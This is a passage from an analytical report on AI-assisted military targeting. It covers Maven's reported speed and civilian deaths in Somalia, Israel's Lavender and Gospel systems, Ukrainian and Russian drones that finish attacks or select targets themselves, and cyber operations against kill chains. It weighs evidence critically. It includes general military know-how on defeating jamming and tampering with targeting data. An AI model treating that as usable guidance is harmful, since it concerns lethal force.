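A hundredfold cut in staff is impressive even if the true figure is somewhat lower, but it compares 20 people in an exercise with 2,000 in a war. Exercise organisers know what every practice target is, and no families live next to it. In Iraq, nobody had a list of correct identifications to check against afterwards. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended one exercise in June 2023, but left operational details out of the paper because the system was in use. Outsiders therefore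 have little basis for judging how the corps measured performance. A targeting cell can also match another's speed and output while misidentifying more targets.

Army leaders hoped that MSS would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. Whitworth said in 2025 that Maven could now do this. If 20 people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision, which is very little time to decide whether a truck beside an apartment block is a lawful target, though plenty to dismiss a water tank.

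### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of Maven say it protects civilians as well as saving time. A Palantir spokesperson called it critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a US defence official who said MSS offers a "better layer of protection". By then, the Pentagon had cut its centre for civilian protection from 40 staff to nine. The claim is plausible in principle, because software that examines every frame might notice a bus that a tired analyst misses.

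In November 2026, Airwars and the American news site The Intercept published the most direct test of this claim so far. According to Manson, Maven's AI reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so it could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny reports the results, and the deaths per strike and the final column are calculated from them.

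| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | at least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike.

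The rise in the share of strikes that hurt civilians is based on few cases, roughly nine strikes before Maven and 31 after. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The data therefore give no sign that Maven made strikes safer, and they are only weak evidence that it made each strike more dangerous.

Maven may have contributed to the increase in strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up targeting, but the US government also loosened its rules for strikes that year. In March 2017, President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, US forces could previously target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they posed a threat to the United States, but the new directive let them kill anyone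 they judged to be a member. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that lower-ranking commanders could now authorise strikes, and that strikes required less certainty about civilian casualties. US forces also used private contractors more.

Looser rules could explain both the additional strikes and the higher toll per strike, even if software played no part. About nine months of the "before Maven" period also came after the rules changed, which further complicates the comparison. Splitting that period at March 2017 would help separate the effect of the rules from that of the software. The Intercept acknowledges these other factors and says secrecy makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role across a large sample of cases.

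The counts are also uncertain. Several countries have carried out strikes in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' broad criteria may attribute some of the other countries' strikes to the United States. Narrower criteria could miss covert American strikes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths over the whole campaign since 2007, while US forces acknowledge five.

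The Intercept's article includes a reply from Palantir but none from the Pentagon. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that which strikes Maven assisted remains classified. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. That would have made it easy to try out immature software there but hard to measure its effects.

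A later case in Iraq suggests that the military may not have the necessary records either. US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2 February 2024. CENTCOM's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty from the strikes and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence.

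Airwars and the British newspaper The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error. A US military spokesperson replied that an investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI at any point in targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. The two answers are hard to reconcile. To find out whether Maven reduces civilian harm, the Pentagon would have to record which strikes used it and compare them with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules.

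### Gospel and Lavender

+972 Magazine, a news site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, revealed two tools that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have used in Gaza. In 2023 +972 reported on one of them, Habsora (Hebrew for "the Gospel"), which marks buildings and facilities that militants may be using. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* summarises the report, in which a former intelligence officer called the system "a mass assassination factory".

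The +972 investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as potential targets, appeared in April 2024. It relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and been directly involved with AI targeting, according to a reprint in Progressive Hub, *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*. By the officers' account, as reported in Fortune (2024), the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list contained as many as 37,000 names. The dataset behind the system also included some civil defence workers, whose job is rescue and firefighting. If the software treated them as examples of militants, it would have raised the scores of people with similar habits.

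The officers said that the army knew the system was only about 90% accurate. Even so, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence or ask why the system had chosen someone. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) quotes a source saying that people often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one person could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 9,250 hours at 15 minutes each.

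A third system, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted the military when a targeted man returned home, often to his family. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), one source told The Guardian that they had been authorised to kill 15 to 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking target. In this account, the software supplied the names, but commanders decided how many bystanders could be killed in an attack on each target. If the man had been misidentified, a strike on his home could kill an entire household with no fighter in it.

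In a reply to The Guardian, the IDF rejected the central claims and said it did not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Under IDF directives, analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and in the IDF's own, stricter rules. In a separate statement, the IDF called it "completely false" that Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously or that it used them to attack targets unlawfully. It said both tools direct analysts towards information likely to be relevant.

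The two accounts are partly compatible. A directive can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Cross-referencing sources can also produce a ranking, whatever the army calls the software. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. But the IDF does deny that AI predicts who is a terrorist, which directly contradicts the officers' description of the scores.

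Neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. The Guardian also spoke to +972's sources, which makes it less likely that +972 misquoted them but adds no new witnesses. Fortune said it could not verify the sources' claims. The IDF describes what analysts are supposed to do but has not released logs that show how long they took or how many names they rejected.

Nearly nine months into the war, the London defence institute RUSI published *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*. Its author had earlier argued that Gospel played a limited part in targeting, but found that the reporting on Lavender challenged many assumptions. The article judges that Israel used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, and that outsiders cannot fully assess the claims without access to the IDF's systems. As of March 2026, according to Airwars, Israel had never officially accepted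 that an AI-assisted strike had killed a civilian.

If the review took 20 seconds, as the officers say, it breached the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, unless nothing more was possible at the time. Most men in Gaza are not fighters, so confirming that a target is male does little to show that he is a fighter.

### Why an accurate system can produce a bad list

The number of people listed by mistake depends on what the reported 90% accuracy measures. If it is the share of the 37,000 people on the list who were correctly identified, then 3,700 were listed by mistake. If it is how often the system recognises a fighter, the number could be much higher, because fighters are rare, like the missile launchers among the trucks.

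Suppose a population of 1,000,000 adults includes 30,000 fighters, and a scoring system correctly flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 2% of everyone else.

| | Number of people | Share marked | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 30,000 | 90% | 27,000 |
| Others | 970,000 | 2% | 19,400 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 46,400 |

Of the 46,400 people marked, 19,400 (42%) are not fighters. The system's developers could truthfully call it 98% accurate because it classifies 97.8% of the population correctly, but a program that marked nobody would be 97% accurate. To reduce the share of non-fighters among those marked to 10% while still identifying 27,000 fighters, the system could wrongly mark only 3,000 of the 970,000 non-fighters, or about 0.3%.

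The list also gets worse as a war goes on. Suppose half of the fighters die or flee, leaving 15,000 among the same number of adults. With unchanged error rates, the system now marks 33,200 people, of whom 59% are not fighters. A test the software passed at the start of the war would no longer reflect the accuracy of its list, even though the software is the same. A commander who lowers the threshold to keep up the supply of targets would raise the proportion of non-fighters further.

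How much a human review helps depends on what the reviewer checks. Suppose all the fighters are men and a quarter of the people wrongly marked at the start are women. A reviewer who checks only for sex would remove 4,850 names, leaving 41,550, of whom 35% are not fighters. A reviewer who goes back to the original intelligence, catches 80% of the mistakes and rejects no real fighters would leave 3,880 people on the list who are not fighters, about 13% of the total.

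## Drones that can finish an attack on their own, 2022 to 2026

Maven and Lavender propose targets, and a separate weapon carries out the attack. In Ukraine that weapon is often a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by camera feed and which explodes on its target. Since 2023, the Ukrainian and Russian armies have moved part of the targeting software into the drone.

### From a sighting to a strike

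An FPV crew often attacks something that another crew found. In 2014, Ukrainian volunteers flying reconnaissance drones reported sightings through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time the artillery could fire. They built a shared digital map called Delta, according to *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*. CEPA's *The Heart of War* describes many units still improvising in 2022, some with shared online video feeds. Militarnyi's *DELTA Update Will Allow to Plan UAV Crews' Missions* reports that Ukraine put Delta into service across all its forces in August 2024. In Business Insider's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*, a deputy defence minister says that before Delta, passing on a target could take up to 72 hours. That figure is a worst case, so it doesn't show how much time Delta saves on a typical target.

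A US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine describes the process in the Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*. An operator watches 30 live feeds in Vezha, Delta's video tool, while a program called Avengers scans a larger set of feeds and flags a probable vehicle. The operator checks the image and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer" or "car". The label goes on the map with the object's coordinates, the time, the picture and the user name of the person who reported it, so an attack crew can ask that person whether the vehicle is still moving.

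Ukraine's defence ministry says Avengers identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. The 70% figure leaves out false alarms, so it doesn't show how many detections the operators have to reject.

Staff can then assign the target to a crew through the Target Hub module, according to Militarnyi's *DELTA System Scalable to All Levels of Command*. Another module, Mission Control, sets crews' areas and routes and coordinates their flights with air defence and electronic warfare units. The local commander often already has the authority to attack. Not having to send the request to a distant headquarters saves time, but it also removes people who might have refused the strike.

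The American pilot, who wants the US Army to buy Delta, also describes an exercise in Germany in which a platoon-sized Ukrainian group with Delta stopped a US armoured brigade. The Ukrainians also had years of combat experience, so the exercise can't show how much Delta contributed.

After the strike, crews upload the result. In *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports 200,218 confirmed hits for June 2026, up from 105,798 in January. These include downed enemy drones and hits on shelters, so they are not a count of vehicles destroyed or people killed. The ministry also says Delta collected 820,000 reports on results over the past year. If monthly hits rose steadily from January to June, those six months alone would exceed that total, so the figures must measure different things. The most successful units receive rewards, which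 encourages crews to film their strikes and perhaps to interpret doubtful footage generously.

Companies also use combat footage to train the next version of the software. Military authorities can select relevant material and let companies train their models on it in a protected environment, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. But a drone that loses its radio link before impact can't send back footage of the hit, so the attacks that software finishes alone are the hardest to assess and learn from unless another drone is watching.

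Russia has been trying to match Delta. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025), by an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, argues that Russia needs a comparable system to train drones that can tell targets apart. A year later, Russia was nevertheless testing drones that appeared to select their own targets, using software trained on a few kinds of object.

### Five functions under one word

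CSIS notes that Ukrainian sources often call a drone "autonomous" when they mean only that it has no crew on board. Manufacturers use the word for several functions, which have reached different stages. The table gives each function's status in late 2026, though much of the evidence comes from officials and manufacturers.

| Function | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating without satellite signals | Regular use | Regular use |
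| Recognising kinds of object | Regular use | Combat trials; wider use claimed |
| Holding a target that a person chose | Regular use | Regular use |
| Selecting a target unaided | Combat trials | Combat trials; daily use claimed |
| Coordinating several drones | Trials | Trials; self-organising groups claimed |

A drone can navigate without satellites if an onboard computer compares the camera's view with stored images of the terrain. Ukrainian investigators have found such images in Russian drones. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying its medium-range strike drones no longer need reliable GPS. *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (BBC) says AI tools "probably" assisted Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases.

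Recognition works as it does in Maven. CSIS reports that Ukrainian drones recognised equipment at an average of 1 km in combat by early 2025. But one Ukrainian manufacturer told reporters in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to Stepanenko. Cameras and drones differ, and the same manufacturer said guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing models. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence believes an Nvidia computer lets a newer version of Russia's Shahed, a long-range attack drone, recognise targets.

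Software can track a chosen target without identifying it. The pilot marks part of the image, and the program finds the same pattern in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. Russia introduced this method on its Lancet drones in 2023. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, about 0.5% of its drone purchases, and Breaking Defense (2025) cites an estimate that Ukraine wanted half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance.

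Use has clearly grown since then, though nobody has published the share. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes with AI guidance rose tenfold during 2026, but it gives no starting figure. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornet drones into Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance. The Hornet is only one model, and Ukrainian units use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems in their strikes.

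In May 2025, a Ukrainian expert saw six Russian drones with differently coloured wings. The colours were reportedly meant to help the drones recognise one another, although drones can fly together without coordinating. Ukraine was meanwhile testing a "mothership" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 km and, according to its developers, can find and strike targets autonomously. Stepanenko thought it was unclear how autonomous the mothership really was.

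### Why jamming led to terminal guidance

An FPV drone normally sends video to its pilot and receives commands by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, and hills or buildings can block them as the drone descends. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control near the target, when steering matters most. Terminal guidance lets the drone steer itself the rest of the way.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives an eyewitness account of a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a moving car on his monitor, and a red flash showed that the software had locked on. He let go of the control stick, and the drone flew to the car by itself. The system takes over for the last 500 metres. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a combat strike on an apparent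 Russian tank 20 km away, which the Ukrainian pilot said he could not have hit without similar help.

At 100 km/h, a drone would cover 500 metres in 18 seconds. The pilot can take over or steer away while the link holds, but if it fails after one second, nobody can recall the drone for the remaining 17. In that time a pedestrian could walk about 24 metres and reach the car. The pilot therefore has to judge beforehand whether any civilian is likely to come near.

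A drone without terminal guidance usually misses if it loses its link in the final approach. Terminal guidance software turns some of those misses into hits that no person is supervising. Operators can't recall a drone once the link is lost, just as gunners can't recall an artillery shell.

Fibre-optic drones also resist jamming, because they trail a cable that carries the video and commands, so the pilot can keep control until impact. Russia fielded them in quantity from mid-2024, and Ukraine followed. Stepanenko reports that both armies turned to them while machine vision was still causing problems. Besides resisting jamming, a drone without any link sends no signal that could reveal its operator's position.

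### What the hit rates measure

CSIS draws the most dramatic figures for AI guidance from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters a different baseline in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. In Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the company The Fourth Law claims an improvement but gives no absolute rate.

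| Source | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| Official quoted by Reuters | 30–50% | 80%, a prediction |
| The Fourth Law | Not given | Two to five times higher |

CSIS describes its result as a three- to fourfold improvement, but its ranges allow for an improvement of 3.5 to eight times. It also says Ukrainian forces expect hits within a "reasonable radius", not at a specific point on the target. A drone that explodes five metres from its target may succeed against a trench but may fail against an armoured vehicle.

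None of the three comparisons uses matched flights. If commanders give guided drones to better crews, crew skill explains part of the difference. The figures also depend on whether they include drones that crash before reaching the target area. Manufacturers have an interest in high numbers, and officials may want to encourage foreign investment.

Experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final approach by hand because they hit more often that way, according to the Modern War Institute article. They can adjust the aim point and notice when the software has locked onto the wrong object. Automated guidance could still raise the average hit rate substantially if it mainly helps beginners and crews under heavy jamming. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the automated functions in 30 minutes to a day.

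Ukraine's defence ministry has run a more controlled test. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three attempts. A system that hits half the time would pass half the time, so one pass is weak evidence about any single model. But if all seven systems hit only half the time, six or more would pass only about 6% of the time. As a group, the systems probably hit more than half the time under test conditions, but the ministry did not mention jamming or decoys in its account.

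The Fourth Law says its module adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone. Even at 20%, the module would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 15% to just above 18%, which is much less than a fourfold improvement.

### When the drone selects the target

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with about five others. It struck the wall of an apartment building and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators believe operators chose the petrol station and left the software to select the exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

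The drones had cameras but no antennas, so no pilot could have chosen a target during the approach. That alone does not prove the software chose one, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either. Reporters photographed Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But the same computer can also be used for navigation or to keep tracking a target that a person selected.

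The strongest evidence is the code, which Ukrainian officials said was unencrypted and showed which objects the developers had trained the drone to recognise and attack. However, only the Ukrainian side has described the code, and it has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that the original New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Autonomous target selection is the most likely explanation, but outsiders can't check the code.

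Even if the explanation is right, the deaths may not have resulted from a recognition error. The drone hit a wall on its way to the petrol station, possibly because its navigation failed. People had also decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and better recognition of propane tanks would not have made that decision safer for people nearby.

Reports of such Russian drones date back to at least June 2025, when Stepanenko described a model, sighted that May, that reportedly selected targets without an operator's final approval. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says Ukrainian forces now detect dozens of self-guided Molniyas a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector, according to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*. Counting drones in flight does not establish how each one selects its target, even if his count is right.

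Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said its forces were running tests in Russian-occupied Crimea, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the tests. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker, described an earlier, one-off mission in which ten drones went to the front to find and attack targets with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. It is unclear how the Crimean tests fit with those rules.

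Some weapons fall between these cases. Janes' reference work describes the Hornet's optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), soldiers say the Bumblebee, another drone in Ukrainian service, can work with or without a pilot. Neither description shows whether a person chose the target in a particular strike.

An earlier claim had the same problem. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, and described the drones as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had selected targets themselves or that such an attack had killed anyone, and the manufacturer said an operator had to authorise each attack. The evidence in the Zaporizhzhia case is stronger,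 because investigators recovered hardware and say they read the code.

A drone that stays locked on a target its operator chose can look identical from the outside to one that selects its own. Hindustan Times notes that any agreement allowing one and banning the other would depend on evidence that investigators might get only from wreckage. Treaty talks will continue for at least two more years, according to Anews.

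### One operator, many drones

Air defence has come closest to letting one person supervise many drones. In June 2026 Fedorov, then still minister, announced that an interceptor had shot down a Shahed with 95% of the process from launch to destruction automated, according to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026). The operator clicked once. The percentage is a poor measure of human control, because the remaining 5% may include the decision to attack.

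Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs people only at the last step. Chinese state television has shown a single soldier controlling more than 200 drones, but nobody has independently verified the claim.

SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, trained its interceptor on more than 10,000 combat videos. The interceptor can detect a target up to 800 metres away and waits for an operator's confirmation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). At a closing speed of 40 metres per second, it would cover that distance in 20 seconds. An operator who took five seconds to confirm each target could confirm four in that time. If one operator supervised 64 interceptors and they all found targets at once, the confirmations would take more than five minutes.

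The operator could let the other targets go, approve a whole group with one click, or allow the software to attack unless somebody objects. The last option moves the operator from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Approving a group keeps the operator formally in the loop but leaves almost no time to examine each target.

Supervisors also have less context than pilots. A pilot who has followed a vehicle for ten minutes may have seen children get in, but a supervisor who joins when the software requests confirmation sees only the last few seconds. Over a road or a village, the supervisor could therefore approve an attack without knowing of a reason to call it off. The missing context matters less in air defence, where few civilian objects resemble a Shahed and the attacking drone has no crew.

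### Protecting crews and recognising people

Ukraine's strongest argument for autonomy is that it saves soldiers, since Russia has many more of them and drone pilots have become prime targets. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, Fedorov argues that robots and drones should do the fighting whenever possible. But keeping soldiers away from the front does not always require software to choose targets. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that operators controlled remotely throughout.

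Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons could improve on the weapons they would replace, because a drone with a camera could in principle abort if it finds no target, while an unguided shell hits whatever is at its point of impact. Some experts even argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI for this reason, Kramer reports. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, adds that a side that waits for human decisions will lose to an enemy whose software decides in microseconds. His argument is convincing for intercepting an incoming drone, but much less so for attacking a building, because a person has time to make that decision.

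Both arguments depend on recognition working under combat conditions. Footage from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle, then veering away at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. CSIS says newer software can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but needs constant retraining as the enemy adapts. If the software mistakes a decoy for a real target, the attacker usually loses only a drone, but if it mistakes a civilian car for a military one, the people inside may die.

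Surrender is even harder to recognise, because a soldier who gives up is still wearing the same uniform. A captured Russian quoted by CSIS said he saw only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldier until he surrendered. Someone watching the video might understand that a man who has dropped his rifle and is waving a shirt wants to give up, but a program trained to recognise people would detect him whether or not he was surrendering. If he surrenders after the link fails, the pilot can't see it.

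A Ukrainian deputy defence minister told the BBC that a human should make the final decision in such cases, though AI could make it "easier to decide". The published hit rates and the ministry's vehicle test do not measure whether a drone can recognise surrender. Kokhanovskyy's ten drones would have needed an area containing only enemy fighters who were still fighting, and without a video link their operators could not have known whether that remained true.

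## Cyber operations as part of a strike, 2007 to early 2026

Armed forces use cyber operations to find targets and to blind or delay their defenders. An opponent can also use them against the attacker's sensors, radio links and software. Drones and targeting engines mostly make a kill chain faster, but a cyber operation usually takes far longer to prepare than the strike it supports, which limits when commanders can use it.

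### What a cyber operation can add

A cyber operation could serve as a sensor for tracking the truck on the road. A hacked traffic camera might show the truck leaving a shed at night, and access to a phone network might show where its driver sleeps. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Israel monitored nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras before the 2026 war.

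A hacked camera is useful for sensor fusion because its errors are largely independent of a drone's. But its owner decides where it points and can unplug it at any time. An owner who discovers the intrusion can also leave the camera running and control what it shows.

A cyber operation can also freeze a radar display, delay an order to an air defence battery or cut off a guard force's phones. The effect may need to last only while the attacking aircraft are within range.

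Electronic warfare and bombs can achieve some of the same results by different means. The table compares typical cases.

| | Cyber effect | Electronic warfare | Physical attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on | Software and data inside a network | Radio, radar or navigation signals | Equipment, cables and buildings |
| Main preparation | Gaining access and studying the system, often for months | Learning the signals and bringing a jammer within range | Locating the target and assigning a weapon |
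| Usually lasts | Until the defender restores the system | As long as the jammer transmits | Until the defender repairs the damage |
| Evidence that it worked | Often visible only inside the network | Changes in the enemy's signals or behaviour | Usually visible in images |

These methods are easy to confuse. A radar operator whose screen goes blank may not know whether the cause is an intruder, a jammer or a severed power cable. *Digital Domains Are the New Battlefield* (Williams, 2026) reports that a maritime intelligence firm counted 1,100 cases of interference with satellite navigation in a few days during the 2026 war with Iran. That was electronic warfare, which can disrupt a ship's navigation without anyone breaking into its computers.

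### Attacks on the chain's own data, links and software

General Joshua Rudd heads both US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He told senators in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) that state-sponsored hackers were probing American military networks and weapons systems.

An intruder could spoil an attack on the truck by tampering with data or software, without destroying anything. Removing a school from the no-strike database would mislead everyone who consulted it, just as the mistaken "depot" label did. Delaying a drone's position reports and falsifying their times would put the truck in the wrong place on the map. A tampered software update could make a detector ignore one type of launcher, and analysts might not notice for some time.

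Connecting more systems gives an intruder more ways in and more systems to reach. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined. In one test, two people gained initial access to a system in an hour and full control in a day. The audit covered tests from 2012 to 2017, so it does not show how secure current weapons are.

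An intrusion can do damage even after it is discovered. Staff who find that someone has altered a few database entries have reason to doubt the rest, and may go back to telephones and paper maps while they check. Rudd wants military data systems to keep working under attack, and says adversaries could also damage decision-makers' trust in the security of those systems. The best-known public cases, however, concern an opponent's radars, electricity and communications. None shows an army corrupting another's targeting data and causing a strike on the wrong place.

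### Months of preparation for minutes of effect

A cyber tool often works only against particular equipment running particular software, whereas a missile crew can receive new coordinates within minutes because the same warhead works against many buildings. In Breaking Defense's *How US cyber operators could take on Iran in cyberspace*, former military lawyers and operators explain that gaining access can take months or years, and that operators have to keep working to maintain it.

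Access can also disappear before anyone uses it. The owner may install an update, replace a machine or find the intruder. If each access had a 5% chance of disappearing each month, the chance that it would still work after a year would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. If a plan needed three such accesses and they failed independently, the chance that all three would still work after a year would be about 16%.

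Breaking a system in a cyberattack almost certainly prevents operators from attacking it the same way again, and ends whatever intelligence they were collecting from it. A commander who uses the only access to an air defence network may therefore have no cyberattack left for the next night, whereas one who fires one of 100 missiles still has 99.

The effect of a cyberattack is also hard to predict and to check. Software may behave differently on the real network than it did on a test copy, and a defender may restart the system within minutes. By shutting a system down, an attacker may lose the access needed to see whether it stays down. Pilots need to know whether it is still down before they fly within range of a missile battery, so planners have good reason to keep jammers and bombs ready.

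A planned surprise attack reduces most of these difficulties. The attacker chooses the date, knows which systems matter and may need to disable them for less than an hour. Once bombs start falling, people abandon their routines and move to bunkers, so information about their habits loses value. Uren adds that a successful cyber campaign may provoke the defender into drastic measures such as shutting down the internet, as Iran did about four hours into the 2026 war, though he doubts that cyberattacks were the only reason for the shutdown.

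In a longer war, operators therefore tend to return to collecting intelligence. One former operator told Breaking Defense that cyber effects are rarely meaningfully better than standard munitions. Small Wars Journal similarly concludes that some of the world's most capable cyber powers achieved little meaningful battlefield effect in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the conflict between Israel and Iran. That conclusion is more reliable for visible disruption than for espionage, since successful espionage seldom becomes public.

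In a long campaign, cyberattacks have the advantage over bombs that their effects may be easier to reverse, as a former military lawyer argued to Breaking Defense. A bomb may leave a district without electricity for months, whereas cyber operators may be able to restore power when the military need has passed. They can do so only if they keep control of the system and it restarts cleanly.

### Syria in 2007 and Viasat in 2022

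On the night of 5–6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. Syrian air defences did not stop them. That autumn, Aviation Week reported, citing American industry and retired military sources, that Israel had probably penetrated the air defence network as well as jamming and bombing a radar site.

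In 2018 Israel acknowledged its 2007 raid on Syria but did not confirm a network attack. Claims of one still come mainly from unnamed or indirect sources. Jamming and the loss of a radar could have opened a route for the aircraft without any network intrusion, so the raid is weak evidence of what cyber operations can do.

The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, is much better documented. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled modems on the company's European network. Viasat said the attack affected several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, an operator lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. The European Union, Britain and the United States attributed the attack to Russia that May.

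Its military value is less certain. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, first described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. He later said the armed forces had relied mainly on landlines, with satellite links as a backup.

A former American operator told Breaking Defense that the attack had backfired because Russia gave up a valuable source of intelligence and pushed Ukraine towards Starlink, a faster satellite service that Russian intelligence could not read. Russia lost that source only if it had been using the network to spy. Ukraine would probably have sought more satellite links after the invasion anyway, so the hack was probably not the only reason it moved to Starlink.

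Russia continued to use cyber operations after the first day of the war. Later in 2022, Sandworm, a unit linked to Russian military intelligence, coordinated a power disruption with missile strikes and then deployed data-wiping software, according to RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*. Operators can therefore carry out cyber attacks during a long war if they have set up access to their targets in time.

### Iranian air defences in June 2025

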